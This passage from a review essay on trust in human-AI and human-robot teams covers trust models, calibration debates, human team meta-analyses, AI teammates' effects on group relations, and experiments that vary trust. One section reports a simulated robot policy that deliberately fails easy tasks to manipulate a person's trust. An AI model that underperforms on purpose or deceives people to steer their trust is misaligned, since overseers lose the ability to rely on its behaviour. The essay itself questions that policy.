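Accuracy also leaves out how much each mistake costs. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, included these costs in a task where a person and a robot arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either left it alone or stepped in and moved the object herself. The team earned points as follows:

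| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Leaving the robot alone pays if its success rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 3/4 |

The last column is calculated from the others. If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it move the can earns 2p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two-thirds. For the glass, the average is 3p − 9(1 − p), which is positive when p is above three-quarters. So a person should let a robot with a 70% success rate move the can but not the glass.

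Chen and colleagues gave no reward when the person stepped in, even though she never dropped anything, because they wanted to reward the robot for saving human effort. Relying on a machine can therefore help even when the person is more reliable, if saving her effort matters enough.

Their model of trust has two parts. The first describes how trust, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, changes after each event, such as the robot moving a bottle successfully or the person stepping in to move the glass. The expected new level is a linear function of the old one, with different coefficients for each kind of event. The second part describes what the person does. Her trust determines how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. The model uses that belief and the points at stake to calculate x, the expected payoff of letting the robot proceed. She lets it proceed with probability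 1/(1 + e^−x).

For example, if she thinks the robot has an 80% chance of moving the glass safely, the expected payoff is 0.6 points and she leaves the robot alone 65% of the time. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the expected payoff is −3 points and she leaves it alone only 5% of the time. With a bottle, she leaves it alone 62% of the time even when she thinks the chance of success is 50%.

Chen and colleagues estimated the model using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. The robot can't observe trust, so it infers the level of trust from what has happened and plans its moves accordingly. It plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to choose a sequence of actions when something important is hidden.

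They then compared two robots that never failed. One ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most. The other took trust into account, so it moved the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. Among 201 people online, teams with the trust-building robot earned significantly more points (p = 0.006), and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. The gain was also significant with a real robot and 20 people (p = 0.004). Nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

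Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-building robot seems to have done better because people had come to trust it by the time it reached for the glass, when trust mattered most. Comparing only the average ratings would have shown no link between trust and performance.

The experiments don't fully separate the effects of trust and order, because people may step in more at the start of any unfamiliar task, whatever they think of the robot. Adding trust to the model also improved its fit to people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37. That improvement would not be significant in an ordinary test with three extra parameters.

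Chen and colleagues also asked what a robot should do when people trust it too much. They assumed that the robot would break the glass 90% of the time, so letting it handle the glass would lose 7.8 points on average. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3. The best policy was to try the can first to test the person's trust. If she stepped in, her trust was already low and the robot did not need to reduce it. If she left the robot alone, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make her more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

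In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, while one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. This is a good example of higher trust going with worse results, but Chen and colleagues did not test the policy on people or compare it with a robot that warns people about the glass. Their robot could not speak, but a warning light might have had the same effect without deceiving anyone.

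### How much trust to aim for

Lee and See set out the usual advice to designers, which is to calibrate trust. The table-clearing task shows the appeal of this advice, since people need a fair idea of the robot's success rate to tell whether it is above three-quarters.

Kong and colleagues object to this advice mainly because people who double-count evidence can do better by trusting the machine less than its accuracy warrants, but their data show little sign of double-counting. A more serious problem is that a person can know exactly how accurate a machine is overall and still follow it in the wrong cases. Defenders of calibration can reply, correctly, that it means matching trust to the machine's accuracy in the situation at hand, not just on average. But the more closely trust has to track whether each answer is correct, the more the person needs to know the answer already.

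In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt aim only for enough trust for the task, and that amount can change during a mission. If trust falls short, the team can build more, or the humans can take more control from the robot so that the task requires less trust. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand back control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building can work by itself. The same idea would solve the wine glass problem, because the team could assign the glass to the person.

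Requiring "enough" trust sets only a minimum, which is the weakness of this approach. A crew that trusts a failing robot completely has enough trust to carry out the task but too much to notice the failure. Webb and Hunt accept this and recommend warnings and other ways to reduce trust when a robot's abilities don't suit the task. This is also calibration, so their proposal adds to the usual advice more than it replaces it. They also don't say how a team would work out the required level of trust. In the table-clearing task, the points determine this level, but few missions have such points.

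In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) think that calibrating trust won't be enough for human-machine teams in the long run. They want designers to aim for responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive machine pilot would notice that the navigator had missed a message and repeat it, or tell her in time that it could no longer hold its course. Their five working criteria are ability, attention to human needs, clear division of work, awareness of context, and priority for shared goals.

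Their argument is strongest for work with no fixed right answer. When a photographer and a pilot negotiate the height for a picture, there may be no success rate for the photographer's trust to match. When right answers exist, though, responsivity seems to be a way to calibrate trust. A machine that signals when a task is beyond its abilities helps people reject its bad advice, which lowers b in the formula for selective reliance.

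Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that their approach needs more concrete measures before anyone can test it. When they wrote the paper, they were still developing a rubric for responsivity and had not yet tried it with human participants. Lee (2025) presents work on validating a trust assessment for AI systems that draws on the idea. Until a measure exists, nobody can check whether responsive machines improve results more than calibrated trust does.

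## Trust between the humans and across the whole team

When several people work with a machine, one person's level of trust can make up for another's. If a navigator trusts a faulty machine pilot too much, a photographer who doubts it may prevent a mistake, as long as the navigator listens to him. Trust between the humans therefore affects whether a team catches its machine's mistakes. In the drone crews, most of the questionnaire items that differed between performance groups were about the other human rather than the pilot.

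### Three crews with the same average

In a team of n people and one agent, each person trusts the agent and the n − 1 other people to some degree. That makes n² trust relationships, of which n are with the agent and n(n − 1) are between people. A drone crew of two people and one agent has four, two of each kind. In a team of five people and one agent, only five of the 25 involve the agent.

Suppose the pilot drifts off course and only the navigator can correct it. She may notice the error herself, or the photographer may notice it and warn her. Let c be the chance that she notices, d the chance that he does, and w the chance that she acts on his warning. If the two notice errors independently, the crew corrects the error with this probability:

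c + (1 − c) × d × w

People who trust the pilot less will probably check it more. Say that someone who rates the pilot 1, 3 or 5 notices the error 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, and that a navigator who rates the photographer 1, 3 or 5 acts on his warning 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the arrangement can matter:

| Crew | Navigator's trust in pilot | Photographer's trust in pilot | Navigator's trust in photographer | Photographer's trust in navigator | Errors corrected |
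|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 63% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 18% |

All three crews average 3 for trust in the pilot and 3 for trust between the humans. Crews B and C also have the same spread of ratings, so a standard deviation would not tell them apart. In crew B, but not in crew C, the navigator trusts the person who doubts the pilot. To see this difference, a researcher has to record who trusts whom and who can act.

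The example leaves out false alarms. If the pilot were sound, the photographer in crew B would keep interrupting the navigator for nothing, and she would keep believing him.

### The evidence from human teams

The idea that trusting teams do better comes from research on all-human teams. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) pooled 112 studies covering 7,763 teams and found an average correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and its performance. That is slightly above the 0.26 that ScienceForWork's *Trust* gives as typical for meta-analyses of teams.

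A correlation of 0.30 means that trust accounts for 9% of the variation in performance. If both are normally distributed, about 60% of the more trusting half of teams will perform better than the median team, compared with about 40% of the less trusting half. So the research behind the hypothesis supports the claim that more trusting teams perform better on average, but many of them still perform badly.

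Two other meta-analyses found a positive link. Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* pooled 84 studies of 5,582 teams and found an average correlation of 0.34, or 0.40 after correcting for measurement error. *Trust and performance in business teams* covered 55 studies of 3,671 teams and reported a large positive relationship. The three analyses probably share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

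The strength of the link also varies a good deal. Morrissette's figures imply that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results is more than chance would produce. De Jong and colleagues found three features of teams that affect it:

- Task interdependence is how much members need each other to get the work done.
- Authority differentiation is how far decisions rest with a few members.
- Skill differentiation is how far members have different specialties.

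According to ScienceForWork, the link between trust and performance was weakest in teams whose members could work independently, and strongest where leaders made decisions and relied on others to carry them out. Five salespeople with separate customers can probably do well without trusting each other much, while a surgeon and an anaesthetist can't. De Jong and colleagues did not find a stronger link in virtual or temporary teams. A drone crew is highly interdependent and its members have different skills, so these results suggest that trust between its two humans would go with better performance.

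The link between trust and performance held when de Jong and colleagues controlled for teams' past performance, which could raise both trust and later results. Other common causes, such as an easier assignment, are still possible, and ScienceForWork notes that the kinds of study in the analysis cannot show that trust improves performance.

### When trust stops people from checking

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Claus Langfred (2004) studied 71 self-managing teams, which organise their own work without a supervisor, and found that more trust could go with worse performance. Members of more trusting teams monitored each other less. Where members also had a lot of freedom to decide how to do their own part, low monitoring went with poorer team performance.

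The combination matters because people who work closely together notice each other's mistakes without looking for them, while people who work separately have to check on purpose, and trust makes checking seem unnecessary or even rude. Langfred's finding is compatible with the positive average, since a correlation of 0.30 across thousands of teams can include some kinds of team in which higher trust goes with lower performance. It counts against the claim that high trust always goes with high performance, although one study of self-managing teams is much less evidence than 112 studies of many kinds of team.

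His warning seems especially relevant to machines. An autonomous agent acts without direct control of each step, so a team that includes one already has the autonomy that made low monitoring harmful. Calling a machine a teammate may also reduce monitoring. In *職場將AI當「隊友」反而誤事？*, 林 (2026) reports a study published in *Harvard Business Review* in which employees caught 18% fewer errors when managers presented an AI system as a teammate instead of a tool. Their sense of personal responsibility fell by 9%, and they passed 44% more doubtful work to someone else to review.

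The last figure would be harmless if the next person checked carefully, but that person may assume the sender has already checked. The news report doesn't mention whether the label changed trust. People might have checked less because they trusted the AI more, or because they thought a teammate should answer for its own work.

### What changes when the teammate is a machine

Trust between people can improve the work of the person who is trusted. A photographer who knows that the navigator trusts him may admit a mistake sooner or try harder not to let her down. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in a relationship are aware of each other's intentions and trust, and that trust between people and machines lacks this symmetry. Most software doesn't respond to being trusted, so trusting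 it can help only by changing what the people do. The table-clearing robot is an exception because Chen and colleagues designed it to respond to trust.

So we can't assume that the correlation between trust and performance in human teams also holds for trust in an agent, because part of it may come from goodwill that a machine doesn't return. The argument for interdependence applies better to machines, because a person who needs a machine's output has to decide whether to rely on it, just as she would with a colleague's.

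People may also cooperate with their group much as usual when one member is an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which group members chose how much to contribute, some of them with a teammate labelled as AI. Ratings of trust and fairness were similar with and without that label. Of the general attitudes measured, trust was the only significant predictor of higher contributions (p = 0.046), and in groups with an AI, people who trusted the AI more contributed more (p = 0.006). But people who were more accepting of AI overall contributed less, which is hard to explain if viewing AI favourably makes people cooperate. People also answered the survey after the game, so their trust may reflect how the game went.

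*When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a stronger correlation. In the study, 126 people each planned and wrote popular astronomy content with a partner. The partner, either an AI or a person working with the researchers, followed a script with one omission and one vague statement. Trust in the partner correlated at 0.59 with experts' ratings of the work. The paper concludes that misunderstandings lower trust and that lower trust hurts performance.

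The study design can't support that conclusion. Participants rated their trust once, after finishing the task, so those who had just written a good article had a reason to trust their partner. Everyone also encountered both kinds of misunderstanding before answering the questionnaire, so a single rating can't show which kind lowered trust.

### How an agent changes relations among the people

An agent can affect a team even if nobody's trust in the agent changes. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a University of California, Irvine, experiment that Nia Nixon and colleagues published in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. Students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had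 two students and an AI instructed to behave like a peer.

The AI talked more than anyone else in every group it joined, but added less new information than the students did. The students in those groups also paid less attention to each other. Their responsivity, a measure of how much they took up their teammates' contributions, averaged 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups. Their teammates also took up less of what they said (0.068 against 0.099). Students in the groups with an AI reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27, on the edge of statistical significance) and felt that voice and influence were less equally shared.

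These differences did not grow during the conversation, so they seem to have been there from the start. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to almost zero.

Nixon and colleagues suggest that the AI filled moments in the conversation when one student would otherwise have turned to another. Group size is a simpler possible explanation, because students in all-student groups had two other students to talk to, while those in AI groups had only one. Adding groups of two students with no AI would help separate these explanations, as would adding groups in which a third student talked as much as the AI did.

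Graffius (2026) adds in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the experiment tested one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with one fixed persona. The researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so the correlation between how much it talked and how valued people felt doesn't show that the talking was the cause. The experiment also had no strong measure of decision quality, so we can't tell from it whether people's decisions got worse. It is therefore evidence only that one talkative AI may have weakened ties between people.

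In a game experiment described in the interview *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), teams did worse when AI players joined, even though the AI players were individually better than the humans. Bonuses depended on the whole team's results, but 84% of those surveyed preferred their human teammates. The surveys suggested that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced motivation, effort and trust.

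Earlier we saw that a more capable machine usually raises both trust and performance, but in this game the arrival of a more capable player lowered both. Low trust may have hurt the teams, but the correlation between trust and performance doesn't show that it did. People answered the surveys in the middle and at the end, when they already knew that their team was playing badly, so poor performance may have lowered their trust. Lower effort could also have reduced performance independently of trust.

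Weaker ties between people don't have to lower performance if the AI can do what a colleague would have done. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. When one person can finish a task with a machine's help, a team may lose some trust between colleagues without any loss of output, at least in the short run.

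Over months, people who turn to AI may have fewer of the exchanges that build trust between colleagues. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than a thousand desk workers. Those who asked AI instead of a teammate reported lower trust and worse coordination, by at least 20%. The survey can't establish whether the AI use or the lower trust came first, since people who don't trust their colleagues have a good reason to ask AI instead.

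*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks makes people less inclined to seek help from colleagues. An assistant with access to company knowledge was associated with a weaker connection to colleagues when people used it to search for information, but a stronger one when they used it to proofread. The paper suggests that people doubted whether the assistant could tell when its knowledge was relevant. These findings concern intentions, though, and people who intend to ask colleagues for help less often may still ask them when the assistant can't help.

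Relations among the people can also improve while they think poorly of the agent. *Out of sync* (2026) followed groups of learners who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. They gave the agent low ratings for helpfulness, but their view of the team's collaboration improved, perhaps because they were getting used to each other. Averaging the two kinds of rating would have hidden both results.

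People in workplaces may have to settle what an agent is allowed to do before they can decide how much to trust it. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) describes teams at a large technology company whose agent acted without being asked. Its arrival disrupted their unspoken rules for working together, and they had to renegotiate how they distributed trust and control.

### Team size and the spread of trust

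Georganta and Ulfert compared trust in human and AI teammates in two experiments, which Hedrih (2024) describes in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*. In the first, 494 people worked in pairs on a pitch for a fitness app. The researchers told some of them that their teammate was an AI, though it was really another participant who had learned to write like one. People trusted their teammate more when they thought it was human. In the second experiment, 318 people worked in teams of three, and being told that a teammate was an AI made no detectable difference to trust.

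In the pairs, the label changed trust, but neither experiment found a difference in team performance. However, the task was short and artificial, and people may have had few chances to act on their distrust.

It is less clear that team size explains the difference between the experiments. The first experiment had about 247 pairs, but the second had only 106 teams of three, so it could more easily have missed an effect. The teams of three also had an extra role, a marketing expert. A direct test would randomly assign people to pairs or teams of three and check whether the label has a larger effect in the pairs.

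With a third member, two people can also discuss the agent between themselves, so trust or distrust can spread to someone who has not seen the agent succeed or fail. Guo and Yang's two-count model can illustrate this if we extend it to include hearsay. Suppose both humans in a drone crew start with α = 3 and β = 2, which gives each a trust of 0.60, and a failure adds 2 to β.

1. The photographer sees the pilot fail. His β rises to 4 and his trust falls to 3/7, or 0.43.
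2. He tells the navigator, who missed the failure. She gives his report half the weight of her own experience, so her β rises to 3 and her trust falls to 0.50.
3. She complains about the pilot. He takes this as new evidence, also at half weight, so his β rises to 5 and his trust falls to 0.38.

The pilot has failed only once, but the photographer's trust in it has fallen twice. Kong and colleagues modelled the same double counting for AI advice. The navigator's trust would have stayed at 0.60 if she had ignored the photographer's report, so trust between the humans affects how far distrust of the machine spreads. Praise can spread in the same way, and a crew might overtrust a pilot that only one of them has watched.

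Spread can be useful because one person's warning protects teammates who were busy when the fault happened. In crew B, it saves the mission. But people who agree with each other may think they have more evidence than they do.

It also reduces how much information a small study provides. If the ratings of two crewmates correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they talked about the pilot, then ratings from 44 people in 22 crews provide about as much information about average trust as ratings from 29 unconnected people.

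An agent can also affect people outside its team. In the game experiment, all-human teams that played alongside a team with an AI also did worse in the first round after the change. The researcher estimates that these all-human teams contributed as much to the overall drop in productivity as the teams with the AI did. It isn't clear from the interview that distrust spread to the all-human teams, which may just have been distracted.

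### When the machine has to rely on a person

An agent that needs help must judge whether a person will provide it. The table-clearing robot instead estimated how much a person trusted it. A person may trust a robot completely but be too busy to help, or distrust it but help because the job requires it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues studied how a machine's failures affect the help it gets. They had 54 people play a computer game in which each person worked with a simulated robot to move boxes out of a house. The person or the robot could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. Either could also carry a medium box alone, but only at a thirtieth of normal speed. A red exclamation mark beside the robot signaled that it was requesting help.

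Everyone played twice. For half the participants, the robot worked properly both times. For the other half, the researchers programmed it to malfunction in the second game by breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and fetching three out of order. Centeio Jorge and colleagues measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5, and asked people to rate their own trustworthiness towards the robot with a slider. They also timed how long people took to respond to the robot's calls, starting the timer only when a person's hands were free.

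| Measure | Robot worked: first game | Robot worked: second game | Robot failed: first game | Robot failed: second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.15 | 1.44 |
| Own trustworthiness | 48.0 | 59.3 | 45.7 | 30.6 |
| Seconds to respond to a call | 12.1 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 30.4 |

People whose robot worked got faster at helping it, while those whose robot failed took twice as long as before. The effect on response time was barely significant (p = 0.04), and response times varied widely, so a few very slow responses may account for much of the increase. Other signs of cooperation, such as how often people asked the robot for help, did not differ significantly between the groups.

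Trust in the robot correlated at 0.49 with people's own trustworthiness, but most of this link could come from the robot's failures, which the researchers caused and which lowered both ratings. If the correlation comes from the second game, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about 0.37 even if trust and trustworthiness were unrelated within each group. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that people helped less because they trusted the robot less, but call for further work on the cause.

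People may also have had good reason to be slow to help. Every box was worth the same ten points, so a person with a clumsy robot could reasonably carry light boxes alone before risking a heavy one with it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour may reflect efficiency rather than unwillingness. The team's score can't be used to tell which, because the robot's mistakes lowered it directly.

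This makes it hard for an agent to judge a person's reliability. Suppose an agent counts answered and unanswered calls, as the two-count model counts successes and failures. After a few slow responses, it would lower its estimate of the person and might stop asking. If she was slow because the agent kept dropping boxes, stopping would leave the real problem unsolved and give her fewer chances to see the agent do better. An agent that also tracked its own recent faults could try to repair the relationship first, for example by explaining or apologizing, and keep asking for help with the boxes it can't carry alone.

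## Experiments that change trust while the machine stays the same

When the robot in Centeio Jorge and colleagues' game started breaking boxes, people trusted it less, but the team also lost points directly from the broken boxes. Any comparison of a good machine with a bad one has this problem, even if researchers assign the machines to teams at random. Random assignment shows that the machine caused the difference in scores, but not whether trust contributed, because a better machine would improve the score even if trust had no effect.

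To isolate the effect of trust, researchers have to change trust at random while every crew works with the same machine on the same task. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in skill, experience and anything else that might affect both trust and performance. The machine's abilities have to stay fixed, but its results can vary. For example, if crews that trust an automated pilot send it clearer messages and it flies better as a result, that improvement is part of the effect of trust.

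Researchers can't assign trust directly, so they assign something that tends to change it, such as a briefing or an apology, and then check whether trust changed. Asking people about their trust during the task doesn't seem to affect their performance much. In *Adjust for Trust*, people who had to report their trust made the right decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who didn't.

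### Training crews for a fallible pilot

Johnson and colleagues came close to this design in the drone simulator. They recruited 60 people for 30 crews, with a hidden experimenter again playing the pilot, and split the crews evenly among three kinds of training. They report assigning people to roles at random, but not how they assigned crews to training. Every crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five missions in the same seven-hour session. The first mission had no faults, and the other four had two each.

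- Control training covered the controls, the roles and the basic messages needed to photograph a target.
- Calibration training added a warning that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so people would have to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot replied late, and a researcher prompted the crew to send the message again.
- Coordination training taught people what information their teammates had and encouraged them to share it. During practice the pilot set an example, waiting only 20 seconds before it sent or requested information, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups.

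After practice, the pilot followed the standard script for everyone. Participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" after the first and last missions. The efficiency score for each target started at 1,000 points and dropped by one point for every second the aircraft spent in the target zone and by 200 for a missed photograph.

| Measure | Coordination and control | Calibration and control | Coordination and calibration |
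|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Calibration higher (p = 0.002) | Calibration higher (p = 0.049) |
| Recovery from the pilot's own faults | Coordination better (p = 0.024) | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Efficiency at targets | Coordination better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) | No significant difference (p = 0.160) |
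| Information sent per request | Coordination higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) | Coordination higher (p = 0.006) |

Coordination training helped with the pilot's own faults, but training made no detectable difference when displays or communications failed (p = 0.853). Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help with the pilot's faults, because crews would notice them without giving up on the pilot, and coordination training to help with failed displays and communications.

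Calibration training seems to have prevented a fall in trust more than it raised trust. Crews who had the training gave similar ratings after the first and last missions, although they met the same faults as the other crews. But this finding depends on ratings of a single statement. On a longer questionnaire, with eight questions about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity, neither trust (p = 0.210) nor its change over time (p = 0.214) differed significantly between the groups.

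The crews that trusted the pilot most did not perform significantly better than the control group, but the study is too small to show that trust made no difference. In a simple comparison of two groups of ten, a difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Johnson and colleagues calculated that 27 crews would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but that number applies to testing whether the groups change differently from mission to mission. Detecting an effect of that size in the groups' overall averages would take more than three times as many crews. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have had too little power to detect some effects.

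The p-values for efficiency also imply that the calibration group's average was about halfway between the other two. So the best single guess is that calibration training improved efficiency about half as much as coordination training did, though the results are also consistent with no improvement.

Even the benefit of coordination training is less certain than it looks. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the efficiency test treated more than a thousand target records as independent, although they came from only 30 crews. Each crew also faced only three faults in the pilot itself, so the recovery result compares about 30 faults per group. Still, the results are some evidence that a crew can improve without trusting its pilot more.

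The task may have given trust little chance to affect performance. Only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so when it failed, a crew had to keep working with it or give up. If the navigator could have taken the controls, her trust would have affected whether she did. The groups' trust also differed after the last mission, but they may have trusted the pilot about equally during the early missions, which counted towards efficiency too.

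### Descriptions, explanations and apologies

Telling people different things about the same machine is an easy way to change their trust in it. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people read a short description of another player, either a human or an AI agent, before playing one round of a trust game. The description presented the player as a partner who wanted the best for them or as an opponent acting in its own interest, and rated its skill at 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10. People trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed less warm. But the game involved no joint work, so it can't show how extra trust would affect a team's performance.

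Shaw (2022) measured both trust and performance in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. Sixty people played a game in which they defended a group of ships from missiles with either a human or an autonomous partner. Shaw told half of them that the partner was a teammate and told the other half to treat it as a tool they could direct or bypass. The teammate label raised trust, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

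This is a fairly clean test because people learned nothing about the missiles from the label. However, only half of the participants had an autonomous partner. Even with all participants included, there were only 30 in each group, so Shaw had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a placebo study in which people heard that a computer mouse had AI support. They expected to perform better, but their measured performance didn't improve. Expecting a better result isn't quite the same as trusting a teammate, and people using a mouse have few decisions to make about whether to rely on it.

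An AI agent's explanations do not always change how much people trust it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked with the same AI agent. The agent was silent for 14 of them, displayed short messages about what it was going to do for another 14, and spoke the messages aloud for the other ten. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.780), though the trust scale had only two questions, and people's answers to them agreed poorly. Teams with a silent agent averaged 125 points and those with explanations averaged 114, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

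Because the explanations didn't detectably change trust, this experiment can't show whether trust affects performance. The explanations did weaken people's bond with the agent. People who heard it speak rated that bond at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for the silent agent. The agent chose its next task afresh at every moment, so it could announce one task and then do another. Fernandes and Sardinha think the announcements made these switches easier to notice.

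Other experiments have found mixed effects of explanations on performance. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested 279 people with an agent that had to guess which workstation they were heading for and bring the right tool. Showing people the agent's guesses made no significant difference to how many steps the team took (p = 0.965). Amitai and colleagues didn't use a trust questionnaire, but they cite two earlier studies in which people trusted agents more when the agents shared their intentions, while performance did not improve significantly. By contrast, Fernandes and Sardinha cite work by Mercado and colleagues in which a more transparent assistant raised both trust and performance with unmanned vehicles. People who can see an assistant's reasoning may also make better decisions because of what they learn from it, regardless of how much they trust it.

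An apology after a fault can raise people's trust in a machine, though they usually learn little from it about how to do the task. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of a house search in which a drone scouted ahead and failed to warn them about a thief or a smoking bomb. On a six-point scale, civilians' trust recovered by 0.80 points if the drone explained the error and apologized, and by 0.34 if it said nothing.

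Among soldiers, the apology had no significant effect (p = 0.174). Some said afterwards that people in the military admit mistakes but rarely say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Participants only watched videos, so there was no team performance to measure.

The wider research on trust repair is mixed too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study of repeated failures in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective strategies, while a promise to do better can backfire if the robot keeps failing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the robot's sad face and apology recovered 44% of lost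 trust in one task and 38% in the next. A researcher who uses an apology therefore needs to check that it works for her participants and her kind of fault.

Human-like cues seem an even less dependable way to change trust. In an experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), such cues made an AI seem more human but did not directly change trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, found that people tend to report more trust in human-like agents but don't always show the same trust in the agents' advice during practical tasks. If a cue changes only what people say about a machine, an experiment using it can't show the effects of trust.

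Trust can also grow without any intervention to raise it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling a different movement. Ten teams were all human, and another 12 included "Alice", who was introduced as an advanced AI but was actually an expert experimenter with a disguised voice. Trust in Alice rose over three sessions (p = 0.0007), but her teams' scores did not change significantly (p = 0.061) and stayed below those of the all-human teams.

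Qin and colleagues conclude that trust alone is not enough to overcome poor coordination. That may be right, but they did not assign trust at random. People also gained practice over the sessions, so we can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of experience. The comparison with all-human teams is also problematic because the researchers ran those teams first, with different people, and Alice's skill and equipment differed from those of an ordinary third member.

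### What else a treatment changes

Even when a treatment raises both trust and performance, the trust may not have improved the performance. In Shaw's second experiment, 60 people played the missile game. Half began with a formal team-building exercise in which they set goals and clarified roles, and the other half began with a cooperative version of Tetris. The formal exercise raised both trust and scores, but people who know their goals and roles may defend ships better whether or not they trust their partner.

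Calibration training has the same problem. It taught crews to be persistent with the pilot, which is what they needed to do when it misunderstood them. If these crews had recovered from significantly more faults, their persistence could have explained the improvement even if trust had no effect. Chen and colleagues' change in the order of tasks raises the same doubt.

| Treatment | How it could affect performance without changing trust |
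|---|---|
| Training about the machine's faults | People learn how to respond to them |
| Explanations | People learn what the machine will do next, or the messages distract them |
| Team building | People understand their own roles better |
| Apologies | People pay more attention to the error |
| A "teammate" label | People feel less responsible for checking |
| Higher stakes | People try harder or become nervous |

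The last row comes from another of Shaw's experiments. Thirty people defended one zone while an autonomous partner defended another, and they stood to lose either $10 or $40 of a $50 payment if they scored badly. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often in the partner's zone, and fewer enemies got through overall. Shaw treats the interventions as a sign of lower trust. If that is right, lower trust seems to have kept more enemies out, but the people who could lose $40 also had a good reason to concentrate.

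A treatment can even change reliance and performance without changing trust. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants heard that a researcher would review their use of AI recommendations. These participants used the recommendations less and gave fewer correct answers than the others, although everyone had the same AI. They may have trusted it just as much but wanted to look capable. The result supports the idea that reliance affects performance, at least when the AI is accurate, though expecting a review could also have affected their work directly.

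Information about the machine is a harder case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes with an AI's help. Telling them how well the AI performed improved their results, and describing its strengths and weaknesses made their trust better calibrated. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, explaining the algorithm in the instructions helped people and automation perform better together, but showing the automation's confidence on each trial didn't.

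Whether such information works through trust depends on what we mean by trust. Suppose a navigator learns that the pilot is unreliable near mountains, so she checks its course only there and scores better. She scores better because she has changed how much she trusts the pilot in a given situation, but her overall rating of it may be the same as before. A study that measures only the overall rating would then find better performance with no change in trust. Conversely, when Shaw told people how accurate each of four simulated drones was, their trust ratings matched the drones' accuracy better, but their decisions were not clearly better.

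### Estimating the effect of a point of trust

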